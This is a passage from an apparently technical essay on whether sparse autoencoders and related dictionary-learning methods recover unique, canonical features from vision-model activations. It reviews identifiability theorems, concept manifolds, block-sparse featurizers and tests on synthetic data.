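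The units of a vision model's processing may not match the units of what an image shows. Image content might lack canonical parts, as Fodor thought, even if the model's later layers read certain directions separately. Those directions would then be real units of the model's processing but not of the image's content. Alternatively, the content might divide neatly into objects and properties while the model encodes them in a way that no sum of fixed directions can separate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would still return a dictionary in that second case, since it returns one for any activations. *Compositionality in Visual Representations and the Hardwiring of Our Visual System* requires a mental icon's vehicle (the representation itself) and its content to have matching structure. By that standard, evidence about directions alone would be insufficient, because it would not establish the structure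 of the content.

Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, gives a reason why studying the vehicle alone may never be enough. He imagines a dial with five settings, from 0 to 180 degrees, that reports how many gallons of water are in a tank. In one system, each additional 45 degrees means one more gallon. In the other, rolls of a die determined which amount each setting means, so 90 degrees means an empty tank and 0 degrees means four gallons. Both systems use the same settings and report the same range of amounts. They differ only in the rule that links settings to amounts, and Greenberg thinks this rule makes a representation iconic or symbolic. Someone who studied only the dial's settings could not tell which system was in use.

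SAE training is in much the same position. Its loss depends only on the activations, not on the images or on what the model later does with the activations. It therefore finds structure in the vehicle, here the activations, and the link to content comes afterwards, when someone examines where each feature is active. The dictionary is not arbitrary, because the activations' statistics come from the images and the model's training. However, an atom's status as a unit of content depends on evidence that SAE training does not use.

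Repeatability can't replace that evidence, because it can come from the method itself. JPEG compresses a photograph by cutting it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewriting each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The patterns recur because the format's designers chose them, based partly on facts about typical photographs and human eyesight. An SAE has more freedom than JPEG because it learns its atoms, but its sparsity rule, dictionary size and encoder design also limit what it can find. If two runs agree, the agreement could come from the activations, these shared assumptions, or both.

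Disagreement between runs is just as hard to interpret. If Fodor's conclusion about pictures also applied to activations, disagreement would be expected, because a method that has to choose among equally good divisions may choose differently each time. But runs could also disagree because training sometimes fails to find a canonical decomposition that does exist. The instability of SAEs is therefore not evidence for Fodor's view of pictures, nor would perfect stability refute it.

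Lande's account suggests a better standard than repetition. A grammar is justified by explaining which representations can occur in a system, what they represent, and how processes use them. A privileged dictionary for a vision model would likewise have to explain which activations occur and which do not, predict what in an image produces them, and identify the quantities on which later layers operate. The SAE's loss bears only on the first of these, and only in part. Applying Lande's standard to the brown-fur atom would mean testing whether the model ever represents brown without fur, and whether anything downstream responds to one and not the other. Linguists similarly decide between AB + C and A + BC by testing which pieces can move, recombine or be replaced by a single word.

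The correct way to divide a vision transformer's representation is known at one point, the input to the first layer. The designers made each token there the sum of a pixel vector and a position vector, so content and location are separate parts of the representation, whether or not pictures themselves have canonical parts. Yet someone who had only the finished tokens could not recover the two vectors exactly, because adding any fixed vector to all the position vectors and subtracting it from all the pixel vectors would leave every token unchanged. Even a decomposition that certainly exists can therefore be impossible to recover from the sums without further assumptions.

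## When mathematics guarantees a single decomposition

Each input token of a vision transformer is the sum of a pixel vector and a position vector, but the sums alone do not determine the two parts. Dictionary learning has the same problem with thousands of possible parts, called atoms. It assumes that only a few atoms are active at a time, and several theorems give conditions under which this assumption guarantees a single decomposition.

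Mathematicians call a decomposition identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions admit only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the atoms. Order and scale are harmless exceptions, since doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficients changes nothing. Without sparsity the ambiguity is much worse. If the tokens equal ZD, then for any invertible matrix M

ZD = (ZM⁻¹)(MD)

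and the mixed atoms in MD rebuild the tokens exactly as well as the original ones. Most choices of M turn codes with a few nonzero entries into codes with many, however, so requiring sparse codes can rule them out.

### When the dictionary is known

The easier problem is to find the codes when somebody already has the right dictionary. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that a code is the unique sparsest one for its token if the number k of active atoms satisfies

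k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

where μ, the mutual coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the same condition in the form μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The proof compares two different codes that rebuild the same token. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of atoms that equals zero. The other atoms in that sum must cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so there must be at least 1/μ of them. The two codes together therefore use at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, so if one uses fewer than half that number, the other must use more than half.

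In the earlier toy dictionary of fur, brown, contour, shadow and grass, the closest pair is contour and grass, with a cosine of 0.8. The formula gives 1.125, so it guarantees a unique sparsest code only for tokens with a single active atom. The brown rabbit's patch had three active atoms, and its sparsest code was still unique. But a token made of one contour and one shadow, (0, 0, 1.6, 0.8), also equals 1.6 shadow plus 0.8 grass, and both codes use two atoms.

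A dictionary of realistic size might have 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, or sixteen per dimension. By the overlap bound introduced earlier, known as the Welch bound, μ is at least about 0.035. Even at this minimum, (1 + 1/μ)/2 is only about 14.8, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms, while SAEs often use 32 to 128. In their DINOv2 dictionary, Fel, Wang and colleagues found pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. Such pairs put μ close to 1, so the guarantee covers only one active atom, fewer than the roughly 8 this dictionary uses per token.

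Failing the condition does not prove that the codes are ambiguous, because μ depends only on the worst pair of atoms. An SAE whose coefficients cannot be negative will not confuse two opposite atoms, since a token along one is never a positive multiple of the other. The bound is also stricter than necessary for dictionaries without such pairs. In almost every dictionary of this size, any 768 atoms are linearly independent, so two different codes for the same token must use at least 769 atoms between them. In exact arithmetic, any code with up to 384 active atoms is therefore the unique sparsest one.

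That second limit has little practical value, because small errors would make codes hard to tell apart well before 384 atoms are active, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more useful estimate. As Klindt and colleagues explain, recovery is likely when the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), for k active atoms out of m. With a constant of 1, this allows about 180 active atoms here, and with a constant of 2, about 75. In typical SAEs, unique codes are therefore plausible for most tokens but not certain for all. The DINOv2 dictionaries that Li trained exceed even the limit of 384, with an average of 552 active atoms per token.

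The uniqueness theorems concern the best possible code, which an SAE's one-pass encoder may not find. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such encoders cannot recover sparse codes optimally, and they suggest that this might explain why SAE features vary between runs despite the theorems. An SAE also leaves part of each token unexplained, and more codes fit a token when some error is allowed.

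### When the dictionary is unknown too

In practice the right dictionary is unknown, so both the atoms and the codes must be learned from the tokens. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, solve a restricted version of this problem. They assume that the dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions, that the atoms are linearly independent, and that there is no noise. They also assume that each coefficient is nonzero with the same small probability, independently of the others, and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

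Under these assumptions, a number of tokens proportional to n log n, where n is the number of dimensions, is enough to determine the dictionary with high probability. Any other dictionary whose codes are at least as sparse has the same atoms, up to order and scale. For 768 dimensions, n log n is about 5,100, and the number of tokens needed is that figure times a constant not given in the theorem.

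The argument is about one feature's coefficients across all tokens, rather than one token's coefficients across all features. Suppose fur and brown are each active in 10% of tokens, independently. A mixture of their two lists of coefficients is nonzero in about 19% of tokens, so mixing makes the lists less sparse, and the original lists are the sparsest available. Now suppose brown and fur are always active together, in varying proportions. A mixture is nonzero in the same 10% of tokens, so replacing "fur" with "brown plus fur" leaves the lists equally sparse. The theorem excludes this case by assuming independence, but many properties in photographs occur together, and neighbouring patches of one photograph are not independent samples either.

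Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding the unique decomposition, which searches for sparse lists of coefficients by solving a series of linear programs. Its guarantee requires on the order of n² log² n tokens, or about 26 million for n = 768 dimensions, and at most about √n active atoms per token, or roughly 28. They prove that algorithms of this style fail when the number of active atoms exceeds about √(n log n), or 71. These figures show only the scale, because the constants are unknown.

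A dictionary with only 768 atoms could not represent superposition, which is the bigger limitation for SAEs. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, allow many more atoms than dimensions. They assume that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, which means that two different codes with at most k active atoms never produce the same token. Given enough varied tokens, any dictionary that reconstructs them all exactly with at most k active atoms per token then matches the true one up to the order and scale of its atoms, whichever algorithm produced it.

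This theorem is easiest to understand when each token has two active atoms. Tokens that combine the atoms for fur and brown fill one plane, and tokens that combine fur and contour fill another. Another dictionary must reproduce each plane with a pair of its own atoms. The planes meet only along the direction of fur, so that dictionary must also contain an atom in that direction. The argument requires enough tokens for each combination of atoms.

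The number of combinations is enormous. One version of the theorem asks for k + 1 random tokens from each possible set of k active atoms, which makes

(k + 1) × m!/(k!(m − k)!)

tokens in total. With 32,000 atoms and 8 active, as in the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel, Wang and colleagues, this is about 2.5 × 10³². Their 1.4 million training images, with 261 tokens each, supply about 3.7 × 10⁸ before any augmentation. The theorem gives a sufficient number of tokens and not a necessary one, and Hillar and Sommer say that it leaves room for improvement. Still, most sets of eight visual properties never occur together in any photograph, so more data would not satisfy the assumption.

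Codes learned from real images can nevertheless be stable without a guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold. Hillar and Sommer discuss an experiment on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural photographs. Sparse coding of such patches typically yields atoms that look like small stripes. The experimenters used a random matrix to compress each patch to half as many numbers, then learned a new dictionary from the compressed patches. The new atoms looked like noise, but correlating the new codes with the original patches recovered the striped atoms. The codes were therefore preserved even though the dictionary looked completely different, and nobody had selected the patches to include every combination of atoms. This is encouraging evidence for simple structure in pixels, but pixels are very different from the activations in the deep layers of DINOv2.

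*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2014) adds a procedure that provably recovers the true dictionary and codes when there are more atoms than dimensions, provided that the atoms are close enough to perpendicular and some further conditions hold. The procedure first clusters the data to estimate the dictionary roughly, then alternates between finding sparse codes for the current dictionary and finding the dictionary that best fits those codes. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round, and the estimates converge to the exact dictionary and codes. *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the alternation by itself and guarantees recovery only from a start close enough to the true dictionary. Standard SAE training starts from random weights and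 has no clustering step to bring it close.

Donoho and Victoria Stodden asked a similar question about non-negative matrix factorization in 2003, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* They gave three conditions for images. Every image must be a sum of parts in non-negative amounts. Each part, in each of its positions, must have some pixel that no other part ever touches. The collection must also contain every combination of parts and positions. They built a collection that nearly meets these conditions, with 256 pictures of a stick-figure swimmer whose four limbs each take four positions (4⁴ = 256). The factorization recovered the limbs, but with traces of the torso, which appears in every picture and never moves. Parts are thus identifiable because they vary separately, and a part that never varies cannot be isolated from the data.

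These theorems also assume that the tokens are sparse sums of some set of vectors. Klindt and colleagues point to a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that would partly justify this assumption. If images are generated from hidden variables by a process of a certain form, a network that classifies them with the lowest possible loss must represent those variables up to a linear transformation. But the theorem assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, so it does not cover superposition. It also applies to networks trained on class labels, and DINOv2 was trained without them.

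### Points on a circle

Uniqueness can fail completely even when reconstruction is perfect and the codes are sparse. Suppose that one property of an image, such as the direction in which an edge faces, moves the token around a circle in a plane, and that all directions are equally common. The points are (cos φ, sin φ), with φ anywhere from 0 to 360 degrees. Take four atoms at right angles to each other:

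(1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1)

Every point lies on an atom or between two neighbouring ones, so it equals a combination of at most two atoms with positive coefficients. For instance, a point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the first atom plus 0.5 times the second.

Rotating all four atoms by 45 degrees gives a new dictionary that also rebuilds every point exactly with at most two active atoms. The average sum of the coefficients is still 4/π, or about 1.27, so the penalty used in training is the same for both dictionaries. But each new atom is 45 degrees from its closest match in the original dictionary, which gives a cosine of only 0.71. Any other rotation would work just as well, and training could stop at any of these solutions depending on the seed.

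The theorems do not apply to this case because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for two active atoms. Whether the atoms are unique also depends on how the data are distributed along the circle. Here the points are evenly spread. If most of them lay close to the four original atoms, the original dictionary could describe most tokens with one large coefficient while the rotated one would need two, so sparsity would favour the original.

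A larger dictionary does not remove the ambiguity. With eight evenly spaced atoms, the average sum of coefficients falls from 1.27 to 1.05, so the penalty is lower when the atoms divide the circle more finely, but the set as a whole can still sit at any angle. Matched atoms are closer, with a cosine of at least 0.92, only because the atoms are more crowded.

The example has limits as an explanation of unstable SAEs. Two dictionaries of four atoms at random angles would have an average matched cosine of 0.90, well above the value of about 0.5 that Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured for a common SAE type on DINOv2. Discrepancies can be larger in more dimensions. If the points evenly fill a sphere in four dimensions, the worst rotations leave every atom with a cosine of 0.5 with its best match, though random rotations would give closer matches. Free rotation could account for part of the disagreement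 between seeds, but the disagreement alone does not show that rotation is the cause. A better test is whether the atoms of two runs span the same plane even when they do not match one by one.

### Concept manifolds

Many visual properties, such as orientation, hue, size, distance and brightness, vary continuously. As one of these properties changes, the tokens trace a curved or multidimensional region of activation space called a concept manifold. Bhalla and colleagues model a token as a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each concept present. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

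An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In global capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the manifold. The same group is active for every point on the manifold, and the coefficients work like coordinates. In local capture, or tiling, each atom is active on only one stretch of the manifold. For a ring of hues, global capture would use a few broad colour axes, while tiling would use separate atoms for orange, yellow, lime and so on. Both can give a good reconstruction. A person would find the tiling atoms much easier to name, but the boundaries between them could fall anywhere.

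Bhalla and colleagues prove that global capture works under the coherence condition of Donoho and Elad, with k equal to the dimension of the subspace. The condition is easy to meet for a manifold in three dimensions, since it requires only μ < 0.2. However, the theorem assumes that the dictionary contains a group of atoms spanning exactly the right subspace, and does not show that training will produce one. It also applies to an idealized decoder, not a trained SAE encoder.

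In their experiments, SAEs usually did not capture a whole manifold with one compact group of atoms. They created artificial tokens from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained SAEs with different numbers of active atoms. The SAEs captured whole manifolds best with around four. With fewer, the SAEs shattered each manifold, using nearly separate sets of atoms for different stretches. Many more led to what they call dilution, in which overlapping and partly redundant atoms are active at each point and no compact group accounts for the whole manifold. SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 were mostly in the diluted state. On a manifold of calendar years, for example, some features were active once every ten years and others tracked the decade.

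A similar case occurs in the vision model InceptionV1, whose early layers contain a family of neurons that detect curves, each for a narrow range of orientations. An earlier SAE study found atoms that fill gaps in the orientations these neurons cover. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that both the neurons and the atoms are parts of one continuous manifold of curve orientation. If so, "a curve facing 40 degrees" is a real property of an image, but an atom for it is no more canonical than one for 50 degrees.

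Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why SAEs disagree between runs, since different bases or tilings of a manifold are equally valid. The circle shows that this mechanism is possible, but their evidence that real manifolds exist comes from a language model. Their theory also allows that some runs simply tile the manifold worse than others. The suggestion matters for matching because, in their tests on Llama, the cosine between two atoms did not reveal whether they belonged to the same manifold. Patterns of joint activity, including the tendency of neighbouring tiles not to be active together, indicated this much better.

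### Sums of convex mixtures

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a more specific geometry for vision transformers, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It replaces atoms of unlimited length with archetypes, which are fixed points in activation space. The archetypes come in groups, such as kinds of animal, positions in the frame, or depths. A token takes a weighted average of the archetypes in each of a few groups, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one, and then adds the averages together:

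x = (mixture of animals) + (mixture of positions) + (mixture of depths)

The weighted averages of a group of archetypes form a convex region with the archetypes at its corners. A Minkowski sum is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each such region. On this account, a concept is a point or the region around it, so moving a token towards "rabbit" has a natural limit, whereas on the linear account it could go on indefinitely.

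The motivation for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. An attention head multiplies vectors from the tokens by weights that are positive and add up to one, so its output is a weighted average of them. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, and this sum of weighted averages has exactly the form the hypothesis proposes. The argument is sound for the output of one attention step, but a token also contains everything that earlier layers and the feedforward networks added to it. The vectors that a head averages also change from image to image, so the argument does not ensure that two photographs share the same archetypes.

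The direct evidence is preliminary. About ten archetypes per image matched or exceeded the SAE's reconstruction of DINOv2 tokens, which suggests that the tokens of one image lie in a simple region. The comparison is uneven, though, because the archetypes describe a single image, whereas the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Fel, Wang and colleagues also found that straight lines between tokens leave the area where real tokens lie, while paths made of short steps between neighbouring tokens stay close to it. They consider this consistent with their hypothesis, but it does not clearly support it, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hypothesis fits the result only if few groups are active at once or if tokens fill the regions unevenly.

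If the hypothesis is true, the tokens of one layer do not determine the groups, a result that Fel, Wang and colleagues state formally. For example, up to a shift, a regular hexagon is both the Minkowski sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions and the sum of three line segments. The same set of tokens could therefore come from two concepts with three archetypes each, or from three concepts with two archetypes each. This ambiguity is deeper than the rotation of the circle's atoms because even the number of concepts is undetermined, and more tokens from the same layer would not resolve it. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest narrowing down the possibilities with information from inside the model, such as attention weights and the outputs of separate heads.

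### The geometry built into each SAE

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE builds in an assumption about the geometry of concepts. The paper examines the region of activation space where each atom is active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, the atoms compete, and each region is a bundle of wedges spreading out from a point, which suits concepts that differ in direction. Because TopK fixes the number of active atoms, it also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

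They tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, some clusters lay far from the origin and others close to it, where no flat boundary could separate them from the rest. They scored each atom with F1, which is 1 when the atom is active on every point in a concept's cluster and on no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a separable cluster but stayed below about 0.5 on an inseparable one. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it used more active atoms than the cluster had dimensions, so no small number of active atoms worked for all five.

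Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures a token's distance to a set of learned points and turns the distances into non-negative coefficients that add up to one. On DINOv2 tokens from ten ImageNet classes, with dictionaries of only 200 atoms, SpaDE's atoms matched single classes best, with a perfect F1 for a few classes, such as the French horn. This shows that the choice of SAE affects which concepts appear, but not that SpaDE finds the model's own units. The test treated object classes as the concepts, and mutually exclusive classes suit a distance-based method. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

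"The sparsest dictionary" is not a single well-defined target for identifiability, because a uniqueness theorem guarantees a single solution only under a given set of assumptions, and different SAE types make different assumptions. Each type could have a stable solution that differs from the others.

### Blocks instead of single directions

If atoms are ambiguous because they can be rotated within a plane, the plane itself can be used as the unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues do this with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into small groups of atoms called blocks. A block g with b atoms contributes z_g D_g to a token, where z_g is a vector of b coefficients and D_g holds the block's atoms. The featurizer keeps the few blocks whose coefficient vectors have the largest norms and sets the others to zero. Sparsity therefore limits how many blocks are active, while the coefficients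 within an active block can take any values, including negative ones.

For any rotation Q of the block's axes,

z_g D_g = (z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g)

and the length of the coefficient list stays the same. The featurizer therefore treats all rotated versions of a block as one solution. On the circle, a single block of two atoms covers every point, and the two dictionaries that disagreed by 45 degrees become two descriptions of the same block. The price is that the axes within a block no longer have any meaning of their own. To interpret a block, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues look at its overall strength, which tells where a concept is present, and then apply PCA to its contributions to see how the concept varies.

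On artificial sums of known manifolds, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This confirms that the method works when the data match its assumptions, but not that vision models have this structure. The evidence from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is more relevant. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe its tokens to a fixed accuracy, including bits for the choice of active units, their coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single atoms, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three.

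Part of this advantage comes from needing fewer bits to identify what is active. Identifying 48 active atoms out of 12,288 takes about 449 bits, while identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096, each with three atoms, takes about 148. This shortens the total description only if the grouped atoms belong together, since bad groups would leave a larger error, and encoding it would use up the saved bits. A shorter description is therefore some evidence for multidimensional concepts, but it compares two dictionary designs and does not show that the model itself uses either one.

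Individual blocks give more concrete support. In InceptionV1, a single block captured the full circle of curve orientations. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a DINOv3 block for arches, in which the position within the block changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top, in both viaducts and churches. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving artificial sun, and the strength of one block followed the amount of light on the object. They had searched for blocks that varied with the lighting, so finding one is less surprising, but it did generalize across very different shapes.

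Blocks can vary between training runs. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained ten featurizers from different seeds on artificial data with 128 known features, half straight and half curved. Most blocks had a clear counterpart in other runs, but some curved features were in one block in some runs and split between two in others. Every feature was recovered in a single block in at least one run. Giving the featurizer exactly as many blocks as there were features did not stop the splitting. A modified selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. In the real models DINOv3 and CLIP, they found most features spread over several blocks.

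Block size is another assumption that the data may not satisfy. With three dimensions per block, Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three separate straight features end up in the same block, where they can't be told apart because the block can be rotated freely. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions to match the sizes of the features, and trained the mixture in four ways, but none worked. By their measurements, the correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size. Training did not reach it because moving a feature out of the wrong block, once it had been placed there early on, would have temporarily increased the loss.

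## Tests on artificial data with a known answer, and against random dictionaries

Uniqueness theorems describe the best possible dictionary, but SAE training may not find it. Researchers cannot check this directly on DINOv2, because nobody knows its true atoms, or whether it has any. They therefore create artificial tokens from a known dictionary, drawing random directions as the true atoms and adding up a few of them with random positive coefficients to make each token. They then train an SAE on the tokens alone, match its atoms to the true ones, and either average the cosine similarities of the pairs or count how many true atoms have a close match.

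### How many true atoms an SAE recovers

Choi and colleagues ran this test in 16 settings. Each token had 768 coordinates, as in the base versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and an average of 60 active atoms. The true dictionary had between 3,072 and 12,288 atoms. For each size, they varied how evenly activity was spread across the atoms, from an equal spread to a steep distribution in which an atom's chance of being active is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. With 12,288 atoms, the steepest distribution makes the six most common atoms active in every token and the rarest active in about one token in 2,000. Each SAE was trained on a million tokens, five times over.

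The table shows the average cosine between true atoms and their matches when all atoms are equally common. At each step, MP-SAE selects the atom that best explains what is left of the token. Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder and optimizes the code of each token separately.

| True atoms | ReLU | TopK | MP-SAE | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
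| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The TopK score of 0.18 is barely above chance, which is about 0.14 for a dictionary of this size. Because the scores are averages, a score of 0.81 could mean that every atom is 36 degrees off, or that about four in five are nearly right and the rest are no better than random.

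Ordinary SAE training missed the right dictionary, but not because the data were ambiguous. By the compressed-sensing estimate (with a constant of 1), identifying 60 active atoms out of 12,288 takes roughly 320 dimensions, and the tokens had 768. ConSDL also found nearly the right dictionary from the same kind of data.

With 3,072 atoms, uneven use of atoms lowered the TopK score from 0.98 to 0.75 in the steepest setting. With 12,288 atoms, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.36, probably because the most common atoms became easier to learn.

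Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, counted recovered atoms instead of averaging cosines. They placed 3,200 true atoms in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per token, and gave each SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When all atoms were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of which trains a series of nested dictionaries) recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true atoms had a match with a cosine above 0.8. All three types still explained about 67% of the variance in the tokens.

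In a second version of the test, the most common atoms were active in about 6% of tokens and the rarest in about three tokens per million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the atoms and the others recovered 7% to 9%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct tokens fairly well with mostly wrong atoms. Nearly all the recovered atoms were among the most common.

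TopK succeeded with 32 atoms per dimension in Korznikov and colleagues' first test but failed with 12 per dimension in Choi and colleagues' test, so the results do not give a simple rule about dictionary size. The tests also differ in sparsity, number of dimensions and training, any of which could explain the different outcomes.

### The amortization gap

An SAE's encoder computes each token's code in one pass, using the same weights for all tokens, whereas sparse coding keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the best code for each token. The amortization gap is the error that comes from predicting the code instead of searching for it. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

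O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard SAE encoder cannot recover the right code for every token when there are more atoms than dimensions. Their theorem covers tokens for which compressed sensing guarantees that the right code can be found.

The reason is a shortage of dimensions. To measure the amount of fur in a token correctly, whatever else is active, the encoder needs a weight vector whose dot product is 1 with the fur atom and 0 with every other atom. But if there are more atoms than dimensions, the other atoms normally span the whole space, and the only vector perpendicular to all of them is zero. No weight vector then meets both conditions, so the encoder's estimate of fur is a little too high or too low depending on what else the token contains.

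The theorem does not give the size of the error. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on small artificial problems with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, the coefficients from an encoder with an extra layer correlated nearly 10% better with the true ones than a standard encoder's did. Searching for the coefficients separately for each token did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% on both the atoms and the coefficients.

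Choi and colleagues measured the gap at a more realistic size. They kept each trained SAE's dictionary fixed, discarded the encoder's codes and searched for better ones. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 atoms and equal use, the correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.81 to 0.92. With 12,288 atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the atoms themselves were wrong.

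They suspect that the poor codes also make the atoms wrong. During training, each update to an atom depends on the encoder's predicted coefficients, so errors in the code cause errors in the dictionary. ConSDL avoids this by alternating between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, like the procedure of Agarwal and colleagues. It finds each token's code by repeatedly adjusting the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinking them slightly and setting negative ones to zero.

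In all 16 settings, ConSDL's atoms had an average cosine of at least 0.92 with the true atoms, and its coefficients had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true coefficients. But in the steepest settings, it used between 103 and 128 atoms per token when the true number was about 60.

This result is consistent with the suspicion but does not isolate the cause, because ConSDL differs from an SAE in two other ways. After choosing the active atoms, it re-estimates their coefficients without the sparsity penalty, which corrects the shrinkage the penalty causes. It also penalizes pairs of atoms that are similar and active on the same token. DL-FISTA, an earlier method without an encoder, recovered far less of the dictionary as the number of atoms grew, so removing the encoder is probably not enough by itself.

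### Whether agreement between runs indicates recovery

On a real model, researchers can measure whether two runs agree but not whether either is correct. Choi and colleagues used their artificial data to measure the correlation between cross-seed agreement and recovery of the known answer, treating each method in each setting as one data point. The correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. These correlations are the best available reason to treat agreement as evidence that an SAE has found the right answer.

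If two runs each recover a true atom to within 11 degrees, their versions of it are at most 22 degrees apart, so good recovery guarantees good agreement. But two runs can also agree because they make the same mistake, so disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two matched atoms are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), at least one must be 30 degrees or more from any true atom that both are supposed to represent.

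Separate MP-SAE runs sometimes made the same mistakes on the artificial data. With 12,288 atoms and the steepest distribution, their dictionaries agreed at 0.60, but their average cosine with the true atoms was only 0.19. In nine of the 16 settings, the runs agreed at 0.50 or more while recovery was 0.25 or less. Comparing only the atoms would have made the method look moderately reliable, but the cross-seed correlation of the coefficients was at most 0.12 in these nine settings.

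The correlation also cannot validate individual features. Each data point averages thousands of atoms, and agreement and recovery both fall as the settings go from easy to very hard. That would produce a strong correlation even if, within any one SAE, the recurring atoms were no more accurate than the rest. Validating a particular "fur" feature would require comparing how well each atom recurs with how close it is to a true one.

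### From artificial tokens to real images

Both groups generated their tokens by adding fixed directions that were active independently. Such tests can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but not that a vision model's activations arise this way. In photographs, many properties occur together and some vary continuously, and nobody knows how many atoms the right dictionary would have.

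Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, so failure in the simple case is already serious. This is plausible, but Choi and colleagues' results for uneven use show that added realism can sometimes help. Choi and colleagues also say it is unclear which of their settings is closest to real activations. Perhaps none is very close, since ConSDL's runs agreed less on real vision models than in any of the artificial settings.

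Fel, Lubana and colleagues designed a test between the two cases, using real activations from images with known contents. They built twelve collections of 2,000 collages. Each collage showed four different objects, such as four kinds of gem, from a set of 9 to 20. They passed the collages through a pretrained vision model, averaged the activations over each image, and trained a dictionary with exactly one atom per object. For each object, they then looked for the feature and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present.

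On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.81 for a TopK SAE and 0.80 for PCA. An archetypal SAE, whose atoms must be weighted averages of real activations, reached 0.95. The results on SigLIP and two other vision models were similar.

These figures look better than they are because each collage contains only four of the possible objects. Always answering "absent" is therefore right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty. If the twelve collections are spread evenly over that range, this strategy scores about 0.71 on average. On that assumption, the TopK SAE closes only about a third of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect score, and the archetypal SAE closes about four fifths.

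The archetypal SAE still has a large advantage, but the advantage is in finding whole objects. The vision model might represent a gem by its colour, cut and shine, and a dictionary that found those properties would do worse on this test than one that found gems. The test also uses at most 20 atoms, so it involves no superposition, which is the main reason for using SAEs.

### Dictionaries with random parts

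Another way to test an SAE on real activations is to compare it with one that could not have learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues did this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. In the first, they fixed the atoms at their random starting directions and trained only the encoder. In the second, they let the atoms move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above. In the third, they fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained its thresholds and the atoms.

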